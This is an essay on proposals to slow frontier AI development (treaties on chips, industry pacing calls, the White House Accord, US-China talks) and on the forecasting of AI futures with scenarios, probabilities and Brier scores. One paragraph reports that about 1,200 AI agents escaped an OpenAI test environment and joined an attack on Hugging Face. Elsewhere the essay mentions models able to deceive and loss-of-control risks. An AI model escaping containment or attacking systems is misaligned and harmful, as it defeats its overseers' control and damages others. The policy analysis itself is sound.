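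The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China had 2 million, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 30,000, slightly more than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. The project calculates that a secret effort of the size it expects would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason it does not propose a longer delay. Another is that treaties do not last indefinitely. The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades but ended in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

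Plan A delays and redirects AI without giving up superintelligence. It would hardly feel slow either, because the economy in the story still doubles roughly every year, as Rodriguez and Cox note.

Plan A's weakest assumption is political. Alexander says openly that the story gives America a wise government that makes only good choices. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defence of a recommendation, but it makes Plan A evidence about whether a slowdown could work rather than whether one will happen.

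A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that controlling chips is not enough, because researchers could publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may share with each other, as they have done with radar and nuclear weapons. Someone replied that Plan A does try to slow work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments from each running a secret superintelligence if both had such an algorithm. This is probably the most serious technical objection, because inspectors would have little to look for.

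Plan A may even make a breakthrough of this kind more dangerous, because it lets the number of chips grow while holding back progress on algorithms. Anyone who then found a much better algorithm would have far more chips to run it on. One commenter preferred restricting the supply of chips and letting work on algorithms continue at a slower pace, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

Other critics think Plan A takes rivalry between the two countries too much for granted. Both governments may become cautious because powerful AI could threaten their own hold on power, and treating a race as normal could make one more likely. These critics also doubt that by 2040 ordinary people could understand and accept a transfer of major powers to AI. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious work on restraint but warns that the options actually available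 may do more harm than good, even while AI remains dangerous.

### The industry asks to slow down

About two weeks after the AI Futures Project published its plan, developers had a practical reason to consider one. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training, slowed other work and stopped developing its next model, Astra. Versions of Astra were on the market by November, but even this short pause shows that a leading company can stop work when it is alarmed enough.

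AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published his call to "pace the frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

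Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by waiting. If he is right, a year's delay would be more useful now than it would have been then.

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. In the terms of the game, both men believe that T is high. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump told a conference that robots were not going to take over the world, so he also rejected the main reason for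 thinking that T might be low.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe, because holding back is then the better choice even if rivals race ahead. It is less fair to a company that sees a smaller risk and expects a more reckless rival to take its place.

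The companies may need permission to slow down together. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to such a deal. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, explains that Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

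Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic is winning the race. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that costly rules would keep out new competitors, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The companies' self-interest does not make the danger less real, but rivals have less reason to trust an evaluator that Anthropic pays.

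### From the White House to Shenzhen

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

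The accord therefore does not slow AI down, but it could make a later slowdown easier, because auditors already working inside the companies could check whether the companies were keeping to a limit. On 3 December the White House said the six companies would have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for the controls would follow by 31 January 2027.

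China's position is also mixed. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that President Xi Jinping called for international cooperation and a global pact on governing AI. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The suspicion is understandable because Amodei wanted the democracies to coordinate first and keep their lead.

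After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither government has announced a limit on training or inspections of the other's data centres.

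That same month, Alexandr Wang of Meta followed up his warning about superintelligence with a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever. Wang still thinks superintelligence is arriving, so the post is mainly about how it arrives and what effects it has. As evidence that companies have a choice, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months for safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every AI company to use most of its computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would redirect AI more than stop it, and it would also suit Meta if its rivals were ahead in automating research.

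### Unwilling or unable

In 2026 the American government mostly lacked the will to slow AI down. Trump rejected the idea within a day of Amodei's essay, without trying to negotiate a slowdown. Congress could also change the antitrust law that makes it hard for the companies to agree on one. So the lack of a slowdown is poor evidence that one was impossible.

There is some evidence that companies can hold AI back, but only on a small scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* recounts that OpenAI paused its training, Meta delayed a model, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of the threat it posed to cybersecurity. Each company acted alone and for a limited time, and none had to endure years of losing customers to a rival. Nobody has yet tested whether inspectors could find hidden chips or tell a forbidden training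 run from a permitted one, and until somebody does, it is premature to be confident either way.

Anyone forecasting a date has to take unwillingness to slow AI as seriously as inability, because AI advances just as fast either way. But willingness can change faster than physical or economic limits. Trump signed an accord committing the companies to outside audits no more than seventeen days after he first dismissed their warnings. A large accident could change his mind further, or an election could replace the people who decide.

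## Whether to forecast one path or several

An accident or an election could change the course of AI development, so forecasters have to decide whether to describe one future in detail or sketch several. Writing a detailed story is a good way to work out how a future might come about, but it tends to make both the writer and readers overestimate how likely that future is.

### What a writer learns from one story

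The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the planning of *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing out the scenario, the authors noticed that the two countries would struggle to check on each other because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. Someone who had only called for "a pause" could easily have missed this step.

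The group advises writers to keep asking what happens next and whether every country and company is acting in its own interest. One reader doubted the question about interests, because a public insult might change President Trump's AI policy without changing any American interest.

Writers can also learn from a scenario they cannot make plausible. For *AI 2027*, the group tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but Lifland told AXRP that they could not make the international politics realistic. Their failure is weak evidence about what could happen, because the same group later wrote *AI 2040*, which includes a ten-year delay, partly by assuming an unusually wise American government.

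Specific claims let forecasters check a scenario against events and correct its pace, as the group has done with *AI 2027*. They also give critics something to answer. Lunt thought the scenario was far off and published rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that readers could later see who had been right. But Lifland was disappointed by the alternative scenarios people sent in.

### How detail misleads

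Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the story will probably not come true even though each step is very likely.

Steps in real stories are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI research is easy and a 40 percent chance that it is hard, and that each step has a 98 percent chance of happening if research is easy and a 78 percent chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen rises to 0.6 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.78¹⁰, or 52 percent. A story still cannot be more likely than its least likely step, however closely the steps are connected.

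Even professional forecasters can rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although relations could also have broken down without an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break and so made it easier to imagine.

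The AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead its writer to overestimate how likely it is. Readers also cannot tell which parts the writer is sure of.

Lifland's point that a story made of likely events leaves out the unlikely ones also applies to setbacks. The AI Futures Project gives the examples of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). The risk of such setbacks is one reason the group's median dates were later than the date in its story.

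The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complained that the group had not seriously analysed any alternatives or estimated how likely they were. He supposed that the story needed eight independent things to happen, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight happening would then be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, so he concluded that the chance of the story's darker ending was indistinguishable from zero.

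Marcus's figure is too low because earlier events make later ones more likely. Once AI had taken over coding, for example, a superhuman AI researcher would be much more likely than before. If the first event has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04 percent, which is ten million times Marcus's figure. Both figures also cover only one sequence of events, and people could lose control of AI in many other ways.

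Marcus's complaint about alternatives is stronger. He acknowledges in a footnote that *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same history until late 2027, and AI progress doesn't stall in either. Lifland says the group added the second ending partly so that readers would not overestimate the group's confidence.

titotal pointed out that many other stories fitted the same data. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed and added that several scenarios would be even more valuable than one. The group compared its story to a war game, which can help an army prepare even though no real war will follow it exactly. It also ran a contest for rival scenarios. titotal responded with a story called "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast. The reply is a good defence of publishing a first scenario, but readers in 2025 still had only one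 technical path to consider.

A long story is also hard to revise. Lifland recalls that moving the takeoff by a year, or making it twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the group made few such changes. After publication, critics found errors in one of the models behind the story. Fixing these and other weaknesses moved that model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. A forecaster with several branches could have made the same correction by changing a few numbers.

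### Sets of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considers more possibilities in *The future of AI*. It starts from two questions: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. It then describes five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, data and investment run short and progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies sell very useful agents and become extremely powerful. In Diplomacy, a major AI accident leads to a slowdown. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete until they reach either war or a lasting standoff. In Take-off, automated research leads to superintelligence.

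The endings can depend on a single event. In Plateau, the leading company trains a model in 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model. If the model disappoints, investors leave, small, cheap models spread, and society has time to adapt. If the model works, a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

The two questions were only part of the method. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, giving 512 (2⁹) combinations. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

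Some of the discarded futures may have deserved a place. One rule was that the United States and China would not enter an arms race unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. This rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Yet Trump was already describing AI as a race in September 2026, when METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about a twofold speed-up. The centre defines an arms race more strictly, requiring both governments to have launched huge projects, but leaders can evidently start thinking in these terms earlier than it assumed. The centre also left public backlash out of its nine factors, because it expected a backlash to matter mainly by affecting treaties and how fast companies build larger models. Jedlička, who thinks social reactions could change AI's whole path, would probably have included it.

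A two-axis grid has the same weakness in a simpler form. It varies the answers to two questions and keeps every other assumption the same in all four boxes. Adding scenarios doesn't help if the same people supply the assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised the centre, and the centre used computing estimates from *AI 2027* to set upper limits for its own, so an error in those estimates would affect both projects.

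*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, instead sorts futures by what governments do. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects, and then halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. In a US national project, the American government races to superintelligence in order to dominate other countries. In a light-touch world, companies carry on with little interference. Under a threat of sabotage, rival powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The team rates the risks as follows:

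| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The team favours a halt and calls the other three trajectories reckless. But it bases its ratings on the assumptions that AI will far surpass human experts and that making it safe is very hard. Someone who thought safety was easier would lower the national project's rating in the first column and might rank the trajectories differently. The team also expects a mixture of the four, and doubts that a light-touch world can last. At the end of 2026 the United States was still closest to the light-touch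 trajectory, with voluntary audits added.

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also uses scenarios to test policies. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and updates a set from 2025. Regular updates are sensible because a set of scenarios can go out of date as quickly as a single one.

### Why scenarios need probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think seriously about each one, so nobody can score them. In its Plateau scenario, progress has flattened out by late 2026, but METR found at that time that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecast would look poor if the centre had given Plateau a 60 percent chance, but not if it had given it 5 percent. The centre has since called for governments to combine scenarios with specific,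 quantified projections.

However, putting numbers on a forecast does not make it reliable. Sarma and colleagues' April 2026 review covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. The surveys, markets and computing models had all moved towards earlier dates. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But nobody can yet check an AGI forecast against the result. The review cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

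They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so several methods may agree because they contain the same mistakes. They are most confident in the trends in computing power and investment and in the general move towards earlier dates, and least confident in specific dates and economic effects. They want independent researchers to test the influential models, and forecasters to predict milestones that will arrive before AGI.

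### Scoring three branches

To score a set of branches, a forecaster has to define them so that exactly one will happen. Here is an invented forecast for the end of 2028:

- **Slowdown (20 percent):** the United States and China have a binding limit on training frontier AI in force.
- **Fast (50 percent):** they have no such limit, and an outside evaluator has found a leading company improving its models at least five times as fast as in early 2025.
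- **Gradual (30 percent):** neither of these is true.

The forecaster then names early signs that would distinguish the branches, such as an evaluator finding a threefold speed-up by the end of 2027. Suppose the chance of this is 80 percent on the fast branch, 20 percent on the gradual one and 30 percent on the slowdown one. Its overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52. If it happens, the probability of the fast branch rises from 50 percent to 0.40/0.52, or 77 percent. If it doesn't, the fast branch falls to 21 percent and the gradual one becomes the most likely, at 50 percent. A different sign, such as Chinese inspectors entering American data centres, would help to identify a slowdown.

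At the end of 2028, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score. They subtract each branch's result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from its probability, square the differences, and add up the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If the fast branch happens, this forecast scores (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The table compares this score with those of a forecaster who is almost sure of the fast branch and one who has no idea which branch will happen. The last column gives each forecaster's average score if the true chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent.

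| Forecast (fast, gradual, slowdown) | Score if fast | Score if gradual | Score if slowdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 percent | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 90, 5, 5 percent | 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.87 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The forecaster who is almost sure of one path gets the best score half the time, but does worse on average than the one who has no idea. A single result therefore can't show who is the better forecaster. People need to score many predictions to find out, including predictions about early signs.

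Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit) tried something similar in a workshop. They chose about twenty important indicators of AI's direction, wrote questions about them, and asked experts and professional forecasters for probabilities. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so the organisers warned readers not to rely on the results too much.

Bets are another way to put a probability on a scenario. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The AI Futures Project wins $800 if Kulveit is wrong and pays $100 if he is right, so he should expect to lose money unless he is at least 89 percent (800/900) sure. The two sides agreed beforehand who could judge the result in April 2028, which matters because people can easily disagree about whether a long scenario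 came true.

### When to act on one path

People often have to act as if one future will happen. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school. If they see a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive before they finish, they can reasonably enrol, because they would probably still be glad they went.

Governments can also prepare for one path if the same preparations would be useful on most of the others. Suppose a government has three plans, with these invented values on each of the three branches:

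| Plan | Fast (50 percent) | Gradual (30 percent) | Slowdown (20 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on an emergency response | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Develop ways to inspect AI projects | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Wait for more evidence | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3.4 |

Inspections have the highest average across the three branches, though they are not the best plan for the fast one. If the relative odds of the other two branches stay the same, the emergency response has a higher average only when the chance of the fast branch is above 63 percent. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 40 or 60 percent can therefore still agree on inspections.

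Inspections seem useful on several paths. According to MIRI, governments would need to monitor AI projects to enforce a halt, and rivals could deter each other by threatening sabotage only if they could see what the other side was building. The AI Futures Project noticed the same need while writing a single story, and comparing that story with other futures gives governments a reason to set up inspections even if they doubt it.

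Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for demanding cases, as armies prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research.

Some plans, however, work only if several things all go right. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a US national project would have to keep its lead, avoid sabotage by rivals, stop the technology from spreading, control an intelligence explosion, and turn its technical advantage into lasting international control. If each step independently had a 70 percent chance of success, the plan would have about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵). If it failed, the United States might have started an arms race that it could not easily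 end.
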